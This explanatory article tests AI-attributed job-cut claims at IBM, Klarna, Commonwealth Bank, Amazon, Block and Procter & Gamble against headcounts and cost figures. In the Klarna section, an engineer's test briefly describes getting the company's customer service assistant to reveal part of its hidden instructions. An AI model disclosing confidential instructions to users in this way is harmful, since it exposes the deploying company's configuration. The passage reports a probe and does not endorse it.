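# Corporate job cuts attributed to AI: Klarna, IBM and other companies

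## How jobs are lost to AI without layoffs, and IBM's 2023 hiring pause

Since 2023, several large companies have announced that artificial intelligence (AI) does work their staff used to do, or have named it as a reason for cutting jobs or leaving them empty. These announcements cover different kinds of events. In a layoff, an employer ends the jobs of current employees. In attrition, staff numbers fall because the employer does not replace people who leave. A hiring pause stops or slows recruitment for some or all roles, and it leads to attrition for as long as people keep leaving. A company can also cut work it buys from a contractor. Outsourced agents, for example, are customer service workers on a contractor's payroll, so the client company's own staff count does not change when it needs fewer of them.

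Companies often measure job changes in full-time equivalents, the number of full-time people needed to do a given amount of work, so two half-time clerks count as one. If software takes over the work of 100 full-time clerks, the employer can lay off 100 clerks, wait for 100 to leave, end a contract for 100 outsourced agents, or keep everyone and give them other work. "AI replaced 100 people" fairly describes any of these. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, was describing an amount of work in this sense when it claimed that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents.

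An announced job cut is one that a company says it plans to make, though it may take years or never finish. An AI-attributed cut is an announced cut for which the employer names AI as a reason. AI-washing means attributing job cuts to AI when the company made them mainly for other reasons.

### The forecast of May 2023

The 2023 hiring pause at IBM, the American technology company, is an early case, though people often retell it as a mass layoff. On 1 May 2023, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would suspend or slow hiring for back-office roles, which involve no direct contact with customers, such as human resources (HR). About 26,000 people held such jobs, and Krishna said he "could easily see 30% of that getting replaced by AI and automation" over five years, as reported in Ford (2023), *IBM’s CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work*. He expected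 software to completely take over routine tasks such as writing employment confirmation letters and moving staff between departments. He thought people would probably continue to evaluate the make-up and productivity of the workforce for another decade.

The slowdown in hiring applied to IBM's whole back office of 26,000, while the 7,800 jobs that make up 30% of it were Krishna's guess at what AI could replace by 2028. Retellings soon conflated the two and reported the guess as something that had already happened. People Matters' *IBM fires 8,000 for AI efficiency*, for example, says that IBM laid off around 8,000 employees in 2023, most of them in HR. Krishna had announced no such layoffs, and the 8,000 appears to be his five-year forecast, rounded up and reported as job cuts that had already been made.

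IBM played down the pause. A spokesperson told the trade publication CRN that there was no "blanket hiring 'pause' in place" (*IBM Explores AI, Automation To Replace Thousands Of Jobs*). The company was being "very selective" about jobs that did not directly touch clients or technology, and was hiring for thousands of other positions. This is close to what Krishna said in the interview, that hiring would be "suspended or slowed", since selective hiring is a way of slowing it. But the statement gave outsiders little to check, and City AM's *IBM could replace almost 8,000 jobs with AI, boss says* noted that IBM did not confirm when the change would begin.

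IBM also had ordinary business reasons to slow hiring, and might well have left back-office jobs unfilled even without AI. In the same interview, Krishna predicted a "shallow and short" recession for late 2023. IBM was partway through a layoff, announced in January, that would reach about 5,000 people, although it had also hired about 7,000 in the first quarter. Its finance chief, James Kavanaugh, wanted new efficiency measures to save $2 billion a year by the end of 2024.

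### Could it happen without layoffs?

Spread evenly over five years, 7,800 jobs come to 1,560 a year, or 6% of the original back-office staff. The full 7,800 is 3% of IBM's total staff, which Bloomberg put at roughly 260,000.

If 10% of back-office staff leave every year, for retirement or another job, 2,600 people would go in the first year. IBM could fill 1,040 of those jobs and still end the year with 1,560 fewer back-office staff. Fewer people would leave as the department shrank, but even in the fifth year, starting from 19,760 staff, 1,976 would leave. IBM could reach Krishna's figure without laying off anyone, while still hiring back-office staff every year.

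The 10% is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. In August 2023 Krishna told CNBC that the press had "slightly misquoted" his May remarks. Confino (2023) reported in *IBM CEO who plans hiring pause for 7,800 jobs due to A.I* that IBM would leave roles unfilled as they came open rather than eliminate them. Krishna put normal departures at 5% to 6% a year. If that rate holds in the back office and IBM refills none of the jobs, the staff of 26,000 falls to between 19,100 and 20,100 after five years, a drop of 5,900 to 6,900. That is 900 to 1,900 short of the forecast. To shrink by 30% in five years through attrition alone, a department must lose about 6.9% of its people each year and replace none of them.

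By Krishna's figure, attrition could account for most of the reduction, with transfers to other departments or some layoffs making up the rest. An IBM spokesperson had said in May that leaving vacated jobs unfilled would be *part* of any reduction.

### What the HR software took over

IBM has said more about HR than about any other part of its back office. In an April 2023 commentary for Fortune, Krishna wrote that 50 employees using AI could do HR work that had previously needed 700. By his account, at least some of the others stayed and moved to career guidance and supporting managers, so the figures describe the staff needed for that work rather than the number of jobs cut.

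In May 2025, Krishna told the Wall Street Journal that IBM had used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to replace the work of "a couple hundred" HR workers, as quoted in Slashdot's *IBM CEO Says AI Has Replaced Hundreds of Workers*. By then, the company's HR assistant, AskHR, automated 94% of routine HR tasks, such as handling pay statements, according to Shibu (2025), in *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO*. That figure covers only routine tasks, so IBM could reach it and still need a large HR department for other work.

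It is unclear whether anyone lost a job. Shibu wrote of layoffs, but the Journal's wording, "replace the work of", fits attrition or reassignment equally well. SHRM, the professional association for HR managers, noted that IBM had not specified when the reductions took place, so some may predate the forecast. Adding the "couple hundred" to the 650 implied by the earlier claim could count the same jobs twice, since both figures may describe the same software at different dates. IBM also sells AI software and consulting to other companies, so its chief executive's descriptions of successful automation at IBM are advertising as well as evidence.

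### The total headcount fell

In the 2025 interview, Krishna also said that IBM's "total employment has actually gone up" because the savings had let it invest in other areas, which PYMNTS's *IBM CEO* lists as software engineering, sales and marketing. Shibu and others repeated the claim as fact.

IBM's year-end counts moved in the opposite direction. The 2022 figure is from its annual report for that year, and the later ones are from *Data and Policies*, its page of company statistics.

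| End of year | IBM and wholly owned subsidiaries | Change on the year | Partly owned subsidiaries | Temporary, part-time and limited-term staff (full-time equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 288,300 | | 8,200 | 14,800 |
| 2023 | 282,200 | −6,100 | 8,700 | 14,400 |
| 2024 | 270,300 | −11,900 | 8,900 | 14,200 |
| 2025 | 264,300 | −6,000 | 8,700 | 13,800 |

When Krishna spoke, the latest count was 18,000 below the one from before the forecast. Adding the partly owned subsidiaries and the temporary staff does not rescue the claim, because the combined total fell in every year as well. Krishna may have had some other starting point in mind, but the quoted remarks include neither a date nor a number. IBM may well have hired more programmers and salespeople. It did not hire enough of them to offset the people who left. (The counts are also higher than Bloomberg's 260,000 for early 2023.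 Measured against IBM's own 288,300, the forecast of 7,800 is 2.7% of staff, so the difference hardly matters to the arithmetic.)

IBM's workforce shrank by 24,000 people, or 8%, from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, but it would be wrong to attribute the decline to AI. The drop is three times the number of jobs Krishna expected AI to replace in five years, and headcount also changes when IBM buys or sells businesses. In 2024 IBM booked gains from selling The Weather Company and part of a security software line, and in 2025 it bought the software firms HashiCorp and DataStax.

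IBM's accounts suggest that its mix of businesses affects headcount more than changes in HR do. In 2022 its consulting arm had over 160,000 professionals, more than half of the workforce, but brought in under a third of revenue. Software brought in about 41%. In 2025 software revenue grew by 10.6% and consulting revenue by 1.8%, according to IBM's annual report. Total revenue rose from $60.5 billion to $67.5 billion over the three years in which headcount fell. A company that grows through software can expect to need fewer people per dollar of sales, whatever happens in HR.

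### Later layoffs and later hiring

IBM gave much the same reason for a layoff it announced in November 2025. Bloomberg's *IBM to Cut Thousands of Roles in Focus on Software Growth* (2025) reported that the company would cut thousands of workers that quarter while shifting towards software and services. In a statement that did not mention AI, a spokesperson put the cut at a "low single-digit percentage" of global staff and spoke of having the right people with the right skills. IBM expected its US employment to stay flat over the year. CRN's *Architects, Engineers Among The IBM Employees Targeted In Latest Layoffs* reported that architects and engineers were among those who lost their jobs. Their work was unlike the form-filling jobs discussed in the 2023 interview. This was not an AI-attributed cut by the definition above. AI may still have contributed, but outsiders have no grounds for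 adding these cuts to Krishna's 7,800.

Three months later, in February 2026, IBM's chief HR officer, Nickle LaMoreaux, told a conference in New York that the company would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for software developers. In remarks quoted in Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026), LaMoreaux said AI could by then do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier, so IBM had rewritten the jobs. Junior developers would spend less time on routine coding and more with customers. Junior HR staff would step in where a chatbot fell short instead of answering every question themselves, according to Fortune (2026).

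IBM declined to give hiring figures, according to The Edge Singapore, so tripling could mean, for example, going from 500 recruits to 1,500 or from 5,000 to 15,000. IBM could also triple its hiring and still shrink if more people leave than join.

In September 2026 Kavanaugh said in an IBM-branded interview series that the company had generated $4.5 billion in productivity over three years and was on track for $5.5 billion in 2026, which it could put into growth and staff. *Workforce economics reshapes AI strategy* (Knight, 2026) summarised the interview. Nobody outside IBM can convert these dollar figures into a number of jobs.

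The most recent cut has a different stated cause. In November 2026 IBM stopped sponsoring work visas and green cards for most of the consulting roles that relied on them. A spokesperson cited "skill availability and client need", as Gooding (2026) reported in *Green card, H-1B visa update*, and the decision came during a federal crackdown on legal immigration. Affected staff could keep working for IBM abroad or leave at the end of the year. They had three weeks to choose, with three months' severance for those who left, according to Free Press Journal's *IBM Ends US Visa & Green Card Sponsorship For Most Consulting Roles*, and 1,125 of the 1,278 overseas consulting vacancies were in India. When employees choose to work abroad, their jobs move to another country and IBM's worldwide headcount stays the same.

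### What can be judged before May 2028

Krishna's five-year forecast of 7,800 back-office jobs replaced by AI and automation runs to May 2028. At a steady pace, about 3,120 jobs would have been replaced by May 2025 and about 5,460 by November 2026. IBM has given only one count of replaced workers since the forecast, a few hundred in HR as of May 2025. That count would have to grow more than tenfold to reach 7,800.

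This makes the forecast look high but does not refute it. HR is only one part of the back office, the figure is a year and a half old, and Krishna never said the replacement would happen at an even pace. If LaMoreaux is right about how much entry-level work AI can now do, the replacement could plausibly speed up late in the forecast period.

IBM has not published a current figure for its back office on the same definition that gave 26,000 in 2023. Its annual employee tables divide staff by ownership and type of contract, not by function. A figure of 18,200 or less would mean the forecast was right about the size of the reduction, but it would not show how many of the missing jobs had gone to contractors or other departments, or had left with a business that IBM sold. Rewritten jobs are harder to classify. An HR recruit who supervises a chatbot in 2026 holds a back-office role, as a predecessor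 did in 2023, but AI does most of the predecessor's work. Krishna did not specify in his forecast whether that counts as a job replaced.

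## Klarna's AI assistant and its partial return to human agents

Klarna, which lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, gave figures for software it was already using, whereas IBM's 7,800 was a forecast. On 27 February 2024, a month after launching a customer service assistant built with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Klarna announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations. This was two thirds of its customer service chats and, by its estimate, the work of 700 full-time agents. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a case study of the project, also includes claims that customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and that their satisfaction was "on par" with that of customers who dealt with human agents. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024.

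### What the assistant did

According to ITPro's *Klarna's AI assistant is doing the work of 700 people*, the assistant could handle refunds, returns, payment problems, cancellations, disputes and invoice errors, and customers could ask for a person instead. Gergely Orosz, a software engineer, found its abilities more modest when he bought an item through Klarna and questioned the assistant about it. In *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024), published in his newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, he wrote that every answer came within 20 seconds. The assistant found the relevant passage in Klarna's help documents and repeated or summarised it, adding the price, the shop and the date of his purchase. It did the same in fluent Hungarian. Orosz tried for 15 minutes to get it to make something up, but could not.

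When Orosz raised a subject other than shopping, the assistant quickly passed him to a human agent. He also got it to reveal part of its hidden instructions, which covered when to stop answering and connect the customer to a person. Orosz concluded that it handed over anything more complex than a standard answer with some order details added. Customer service managers call this first contact for common questions level 1 support, and leave harder cases to trained staff at levels 2 and 3.

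This was one person's test of one purchase, so it doesn't show how often the assistant passed real customers on to human agents. But it fits the explanation Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, gave two years later, that the switch had been possible because customers often asked simple questions, such as whether they had paid (CX Dive, February 2026).

Orosz doubted that this kind of automation needed new AI. An engineer who had worked at Citibank around 2008 told him that the bank automated 95% of its phone support requests in two years and closed a 7,000-person call centre in Mexico. If Klarna could have done something similar with older software, part of its saving came from automation it had put off.

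### Who was affected

The 700 workers were outsourced, not Klarna employees, Siemiatkowski said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. Klarna bought customer service from large contractors and had needed 3,000 agents on average. With the assistant, it needed "a little more than 2,000".

Some readers connected the announcement with the roughly 800 people Klarna had laid off in 2022. Siemiatkowski told CBS that the two were unrelated. He said Klarna made those layoffs because investor sentiment had changed, and that none of the people laid off were customer service agents.

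It is less certain what happened to the outsourced agents. In a 2024 post that Orosz quoted, Siemiatkowski predicted that they would move to other clients of the same contractors, which employed 200,000 people. By February 2026 he was saying that they had done so and that "nobody lost their job". This is plausible, since 700 jobs are only 0.35% of 200,000. But Klarna did not employ the agents, and Siemiatkowski offered no figures from the contractors.

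### Testing the figure of 700

Dividing 2.3 million conversations by 700 agents gives about 3,290 per agent per month, or about one every three minutes for a full-time agent working roughly 160 hours a month. If a conversation used to take 11 minutes, each agent would have had to handle nearly four at once. Handling them one at a time would have taken about 2,600 agents.

Agents handle several chats at once (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Klarna CEO*), so customers wait while the agent answers someone else. The 11 minutes may therefore include a good deal of waiting, which would make 700 a reasonable estimate of the labour saved. The fall from 11 minutes to 2 would then reflect shorter waits as much as faster answers.

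The assistant took two thirds of the chats, but the 700 agents it replaced were only 23% of 3,000. The remaining third, about 1.15 million chats a month, was left to some 2,300 agents, or 500 chats each. On these figures, each remaining agent handled less than a sixth as many chats as each agent the assistant replaced. One explanation is that the assistant took the short, easy questions. The remaining agents may also have answered phone calls and emails, and some of the assistant's 2.3 million conversations must have been handed over to a person who did part of the work. Klarna has not explained its method, but applying the two-thirds share to all 3,000 agents would have given a more flattering figure of 2,000.

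The amount per job is less certain. Dividing $40 million by 700 agents gives about $57,000 each. Orosz instead took 700 to be the number of agents on duty at any moment and multiplied it by three to cover round-the-clock shifts, which gave 2,100 jobs at $19,000 each. That total is consistent with the two-thirds share of chats, but it conflicts with Klarna's own account. Losing 2,100 of 3,000 agents would leave 900, but Siemiatkowski said Klarna still needed more than 2,000. A full-time equivalent also already accounts for shifts, because three people who each work one full-time shift count as three.

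Siemiatkowski told CBS that the $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for its contractors in 2024 and what it now expected to pay them. If that budget allowed for growth, some of the $40 million was for agents Klarna had not yet used.

### Klarna's own employees

Klarna's payroll also shrank, but these were different people. The company had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 at the end of 2023 and 3,422 at the end of 2024, a fall of 2,105, or 38%, over the two years. Banking Dive reported these counts from a filing that Klarna published in March 2025 for its stock market listing.

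Much of Klarna's reduction in staff came from attrition. According to Fortune (2025), the company stopped hiring in late 2023, when it had about 4,500 staff, and about 20% of its staff were leaving each year. A 20% drop from the 4,352 employees it had at the end of 2023 would leave 3,482, which is within 60 of the actual count a year later. IBM, where normal attrition is 5% to 6%, could not shrink nearly as fast by leaving jobs unfilled.

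However, attrition after the hiring stop does not explain the decline in 2023. If Klarna had about 4,500 staff when it stopped recruiting, roughly 1,000 of the total decline of 2,105, or about half, came before the stop and before the customer service assistant existed. Klarna may already have been hiring very little, or some of the earlier layoffs may have taken effect in 2023.

In its filing, Klarna attributed the decline to a "strategic decision to reduce our overall headcount" and to using AI to run more efficiently. It had strong reasons to cut staff even without AI. Its valuation fell from as much as $45 billion in 2021 to as little as $6.5 billion in 2022, according to American Banker's *Klarna files for long-awaited U.S. IPO*. It lost $244 million in 2023, and its $21 million profit in 2024 depended on a $171 million gain from selling its checkout business. Any staff who left with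 that business would also count toward the decline in headcount.

### Service costs before and after the assistant

The filing also reports Klarna's spending on customer service and operations, which is a better test of the assistant than the headcount because it should include the contractors' fees. The newsletter Fintech Takes picked out the spending figures.

| Year | Customer service and operations costs | Change on the year | Value of purchases through Klarna | Cost per $1,000 of purchases |
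|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | | about $83 billion | $3.47 |
| 2023 | $240 million | −$47 million | about $92 billion | $2.61 |
| 2024 | $203 million | −$37 million | $105 billion | $1.93 |

(The purchase values for 2022 and 2023 follow from the growth rates in the filing, 14% in 2024 and 27% over the two years together.)

Fintech Takes pointed out that Klarna's service costs fell by more in the year before the assistant launched than in its first year of use. On this reading, Klarna was already cutting those costs by other means, and the assistant at most continued the trend.

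The figures can also be read more favorably to AI. The cost per $1,000 of purchases fell by 25% in 2023 and by 26% in 2024. The easiest savings usually come first, so a second cut of that size may well have required something new. Klarna was also already using some AI in 2023. Siemiatkowski told CBS that human agents had been using an AI "co-pilot" before the assistant went live.

If Klarna's costs had grown in line with purchases in 2024, it would have spent about $274 million, or $71 million more than it did. According to American Banker, Klarna said in the filing that the assistant saved more than $39 million that year and did the work of 800 people. The claimed saving is smaller than the $71 million difference, so other causes could account for the rest. The accounts don't show whether costs would have fallen just as far without the assistant.

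Klarna's other estimates of AI savings are a reason for caution. Fortune reported in February 2025 that AI was saving the company about $10 million a year in marketing. A month later, American Banker reported that the filing put the figure for AI-supported marketing at $200 million. The two figures may measure different things, but the twentyfold gap shows that such estimates depend heavily on what a company counts.

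### The change of course in 2025

In February 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that AI could already do all the jobs people do. In May he told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people for customer service, so that customers could always reach a human. He said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising the service, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Ivanova (2025) reported the remarks in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*.

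Klarna had only two new freelance agents at that point. It was piloting what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup", in which agents choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. Pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. Some agents might be Klarna customers. A spokesperson told Fortune that apart from these freelancers the company would still not replace employees who left, and that "we're very much still AI-first".

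Many headlines nevertheless presented this as the assistant's failure. Siemiatkowski disputed that a week later in his interview with Kantrowitz. He said the assistant was taking on more, including some level 2 work, and could now tell customers why Klarna had turned them down for a service, which it could not do at launch. The new human agents were meant to take over complex conversations from outside contractors, while the assistant kept its share of the chats. He admitted, however, to a habit of saying that everything would happen in three months when it would probably take three years.

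Klarna did not rehire 700 agents, though people often describe the episode that way. It had never employed those agents, and the figure was a measure of the assistant's workload. The assistant kept most of that work. Klarna said in May 2025 that the assistant still handled two thirds of chats, and the company's estimate of the agents replaced had risen from 700 to 800. However, Klarna had decided that cheap service was not good enough for some conversations, and it started a different kind of human service for them.

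"Lower quality" may not have referred mainly to the assistant. In the same interview Siemiatkowski spoke of investing in "the quality of the human support", and he told Kantrowitz that Klarna wanted people who understood the company better than outsourced agents did. A customer service operation designed to keep costs low can have poor human agents as well as a limited chatbot.

Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, was more critical. She told CX Dive in November 2025 that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had laid off service staff who knew the company well. Her claim of layoffs conflicts with Klarna's account that the agents worked for contractors and moved to other clients. Either way, Klarna would lose the experience these agents had gained from answering questions about the company.

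### From 800 agents to 853

Klarna raised its estimate again that November, to 853 full-time agents and $60 million saved. Most of the increase from 700 agents dates from before 2025, since Klarna had already reported 800 in its March filing, although CX Dive gave 700 as the figure at the beginning of the year.

The estimates are also hard to compare. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski equated 1.3 million "errands" a month with about 800 people, or 1,625 each, half the workload implied in 2024. Perhaps one errand can involve several conversations, or the assistant's work had become harder. Without a published definition of "errand", outsiders cannot tell whether the assistant was doing more work in 2025 or Klarna was counting differently. The reports also do not give a period for the $60 million saving. If it is a running total since launch, and 2024 accounted for $39 million, the saving in the first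 nine months of 2025 was about $21 million, a slower rate than the year before. If it is an annual figure, it comes to $70,000 per agent.

Meanwhile, Klarna's customer service and operations costs rose to $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, from $42 million a year earlier, according to CX Dive. Klarna's own results table lists $53 million and $44 million, which is also a rise of about a fifth. Active users grew by 32% over the same period, so the cost per user fell. "Saved" here means that Klarna spent less than it otherwise would have, so total costs could still rise.

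Headcount kept falling, and in February Klarna (2026) reported that it had 49% fewer employees at the end of 2025 than three years before, which works out at a remaining workforce of about 2,800. Over the same three years, revenue grew by 104% and operating expenses fell by 8%. Attrition of 20% would again be enough to explain the fall of about 600 employees during 2025. Computer Weekly also described the reduction as attrition, with AI taking over the work of people who left.

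The same month, CX Dive reported that Klarna had gone from 7,000 employees to 3,000 "by using AI". This overstates AI's role. Klarna had 5,527 employees at the end of 2022, so the 7,000 figure must be from earlier, and the drop would include layoffs that Siemiatkowski had said had nothing to do with AI.

*Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) reports that Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030. That implies a slower decline than the recent one. If 20% of staff left each year and Klarna replaced none of them, it would have about 1,800 employees by the end of 2027. Klarna could therefore start hiring again and still meet the forecast.

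Klarna's growth has since slowed. On 17 November, Klarna (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $1.009 billion, up 12% from a year earlier, compared with growth of 38% in the last quarter of 2025. The value of purchases rose 10% to $36.1 billion, and active consumers rose 7% to 122 million. Klarna made a net loss of $65 million, so it still has reason to hold down staff costs regardless of what AI can do.

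### The missing quality data

Klarna has published several claims about service quality but little that outsiders could use to check them. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, it said consumer satisfaction had not dropped after the assistant's launch, and in November it again described satisfaction as "on-par" with human agents. It has not published the scores behind either statement. Siemiatkowski said in February 2026 that satisfaction with the new Klarna-recruited agents was "through the roof", but he also gave no number.

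The other measures Klarna reported hardly changed between February 2024 and May 2025. It still said the assistant handled two thirds of chats, reduced repeat inquiries by 25% and cut response times from 11 minutes to 2. A spokesperson told CX Dive that response times had improved by 82%, which is the same reduction expressed as a percentage. Either the service performed almost identically for over a year or Klarna was repeating its early results.

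Averages like these would also not reveal the problem Siemiatkowski described. If most customers ask simple questions and get quick, correct answers, average satisfaction may not fall even when people with a disputed bill or a suspected fraud get worse service than before. Checking for this would require separate satisfaction scores for simple and complex cases, the share of conversations the assistant hands to a person, and how long those customers then wait. Klarna has published none of these. It has not published error rates either, though it probably has them. Siemiatkowski told CBS in 2024 that the key measure was whether the assistant made fewer mistakes than people, and that Klarna was monitoring this "very closely".

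## Four later cases: Commonwealth Bank, Amazon, Block and Procter & Gamble

Klarna's claims about its assistant are hard to check because only Klarna has the data. When Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) made a similar claim in July 2025, the staff who answered its phones could see how busy the lines were. The bank withdrew the job cuts within weeks.

### Commonwealth Bank: 45 jobs cut and restored

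CBA told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. It linked 45 of them to a new voice bot that answers callers' spoken questions on its customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. A spokesman said technology, including AI, was "making it easier and faster for customers to get help", as quoted in Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025).

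The bank put the reduction at about 2,000 calls a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. Union members called this "an outright lie". The Finance Sector Union wrote in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were increasing and that CBA was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, but it gave no count of its own. The union said it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank had refused to be open about call volumes.

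Both sides could have been right about the calls, because a bot can handle 2,000 calls a week while the number reaching staff still rises, if customers ring more often. But a call centre's staffing needs depend on the calls that still reach staff. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) describes the 2,000 as an expected reduction, whereas American Banker reported that CBA had told the union the bot was already reducing calls. If the figure was a forecast, the bank was cutting jobs before it knew whether the bot worked.

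Even a real drop of 2,000 calls a week would hardly have justified cutting 45 jobs. That is 44 calls a week per person, or about nine a day. Each call, including any paperwork afterwards, would have to take 51 minutes to fill a standard Australian working week of 38 hours. At ten minutes a call, the bot would have done the work of about nine people. CBA may have expected the bot to take more calls later, but it has not published a calculation showing how 2,000 calls would account for 45 jobs.

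In August the bank told Information Age that it had been wrong to decide the 45 jobs were no longer needed. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that the bank also conceded that workloads had increased. Its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said it had apologised to staff. The staff could keep their jobs, move to another role or take voluntary redundancy.

A bad estimate of staffing needs fits the facts better than money trouble, since CBA had just reported an annual profit of 10.25 billion Australian dollars (9News, *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Decision to Cut Call Centre Jobs for AI Chatbot*, 2025). The bank reversed only the 45 cuts linked to the bot, half of the original 90. The union expected further attempts and titled its media release *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*.

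### Amazon: three explanations from two executives

CBA had claimed that a particular system removed a particular amount of work, so its staff could show that the claim was wrong. Amazon made no such claim when it announced on 28 October 2025 that it would cut 14,000 corporate jobs, about 4% of its 350,000 corporate employees and under 1% of its total workforce of 1.56 million. Fortune (2025) reported that most of those affected had 90 days to look for another job inside Amazon, so fewer than 14,000 people may have left.

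Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, called AI "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet" in the memo announcing the cuts and wrote that it was letting companies innovate much faster. She concluded that Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly, with fewer layers and more ownership", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Amazon Lays Off 14,000 Corporate Staff*.

This is an argument about competition. If AI lets rivals develop products faster, Amazon wants fewer managers between an idea and a decision. That could be true even if AI did none of the work of the 14,000 jobs cut. Computer Weekly reported that Galetti had described the cuts as prompted and enabled by Amazon's investments in AI, but the passage it quoted was about reducing bureaucracy, removing layers and moving resources to Amazon's "biggest bets". If AI is one of those bets, Amazon may have cut some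 jobs to pay for AI, not because software could do them.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had made the more direct claim in June 2025, when he told staff that AI tools and agents would lead to corporate job cuts, particularly by automating routine tasks. Many readers took the October announcement as the start of those cuts. Two days later, on a call with investors, Jassy said the October cuts were not really about money and were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He attributed them to culture, saying Amazon had grown quickly for years and had ended up with too many layers of management.

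The two statements are compatible because Jassy was making a forecast in June and explaining a decision in October. His October account deserves some weight because Amazon, like IBM, sells AI services, and saying that AI had replaced 14,000 jobs would have been strong advertising for them. But he also had to reassure several hundred thousand remaining office staff, which gave him a reason to play down AI's role.

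Amazon's history supports the less technological explanation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the company was limiting costs and making up for hiring too many people during the pandemic. Amazon had already laid off 27,000 people in late 2022 and early 2023, nearly twice the October figure, before AI tools were common in offices.

In January 2026 Amazon announced another 16,000 corporate cuts, bringing the total to 30,000, or almost 9% of its corporate workforce. Galetti again wrote about reducing layers, increasing ownership and removing bureaucracy. Neither announcement identified an AI system that had taken over the work of the people leaving.

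### Block: 4,000 layoffs and a direct claim about AI

Jack Dorsey, the chief executive of Block, was far more explicit about AI. On 26 February 2026 he announced that the payments company, which owns Square and Cash App, would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," he wrote to shareholders, as quoted in Kurtenbach (2026). In a post on X he credited the tools that Block was "creating and using, paired with smaller and flatter teams", according to Fortune (2026). Those tools include Goose, an AI agent that Block built.

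Klarna took three years to lose about half of its employees, largely by not replacing people who left. Block planned to lay off 40% of its employees, mostly within a single quarter, according to American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning*. Those leaving would get 20 weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service, according to HODL FM. Fortune (2026) reported that even people in AI-focused roles lost their jobs. That does not fit easily with the explanation that AI simply replaced routine work, though a company with better AI tools might also need fewer people to build them.

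Block grew from about 3,835 employees in 2019 to a peak of about 13,000 in 2023, according to Parameter. By that count, it had already lost some 3,000 people before the announcement, over 40% of the total decline from the peak to 6,000. The new headcount is still more than 50% above the 2019 figure, although Parameter describes it as similar to the company's size before the pandemic.

Block was also under pressure from investors. It had been restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Less than three weeks before Dorsey's letter, *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported that managers were using annual performance reviews to warn hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs. Between those reports, the cut that Block's leaders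 were willing to make grew from up to 10% of staff to nearly half, although AI tools had not become four times as capable.

The finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune (2026) that she did not think the job cuts were "about bloat." Block's gross profit per employee had risen from roughly $750,000 in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if the company met its targets.

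Most of that last increase comes from having fewer employees. Going from 10,000 people to 6,000 raises gross profit per employee from $1 million to $1.67 million even if gross profit stays the same. Reaching $2 million requires gross profit to grow by 20%. If Block manages that with 40% fewer people, it will have shown that it could do without them, but not whether AI took over their work or Block had never needed them. To tell which, outsiders would need to know which tasks the tools had taken over and how much staff time those tasks used to require.

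In Ahuja's account, Block also seems to have cut jobs partly because of what it expected AI to be able to do later, as CBA may have done on a much smaller scale. Fortune reported that the restructuring was meant to align Block with where Ahuja and Dorsey believed the world was heading.

Dorsey's letter and the company's filing included other aims. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists a flatter structure, clearer accountability and a focus on the most important projects. A company can pursue all of these without AI, as Jassy said Amazon did.

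Block's shares rose more than 20% in premarket trading the next day. The rise is weak evidence about AI, because laying off 40% of staff lowers costs whatever the reason, and Block had published new profit targets at the same time.

### Procter & Gamble: a target for 2030

Block's layoffs were under way within days, while Procter & Gamble (P&G), the American maker of detergents, nappies and toothpaste, plans to complete its cuts by 2030. On 19 November 2026 its chief product supply officer, Luc Reynaert, told investors that P&G would cut 20% to 30% of its jobs, including contractors, in product supply, which covers manufacturing and logistics. Much of the technology behind the cuts is not AI. Reynaert said success "heavily depends on a workforce with the skills to scale and ...", as quoted in Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026).

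P&G did not convert the percentages into jobs. An earlier filing listed 52,000 employees in the affected areas, according to trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), which would mean 10,400 to 15,600 jobs. *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk* (Sellers, 2026) estimates 10,000 to 15,000, based on the share of P&G's 104,000 employees who work in manufacturing. Both calculations leave out contractors, although the target includes them. P&G has not explained how it will count them. If it ends many contracts, it could meet the target while cutting far fewer of its own staff.

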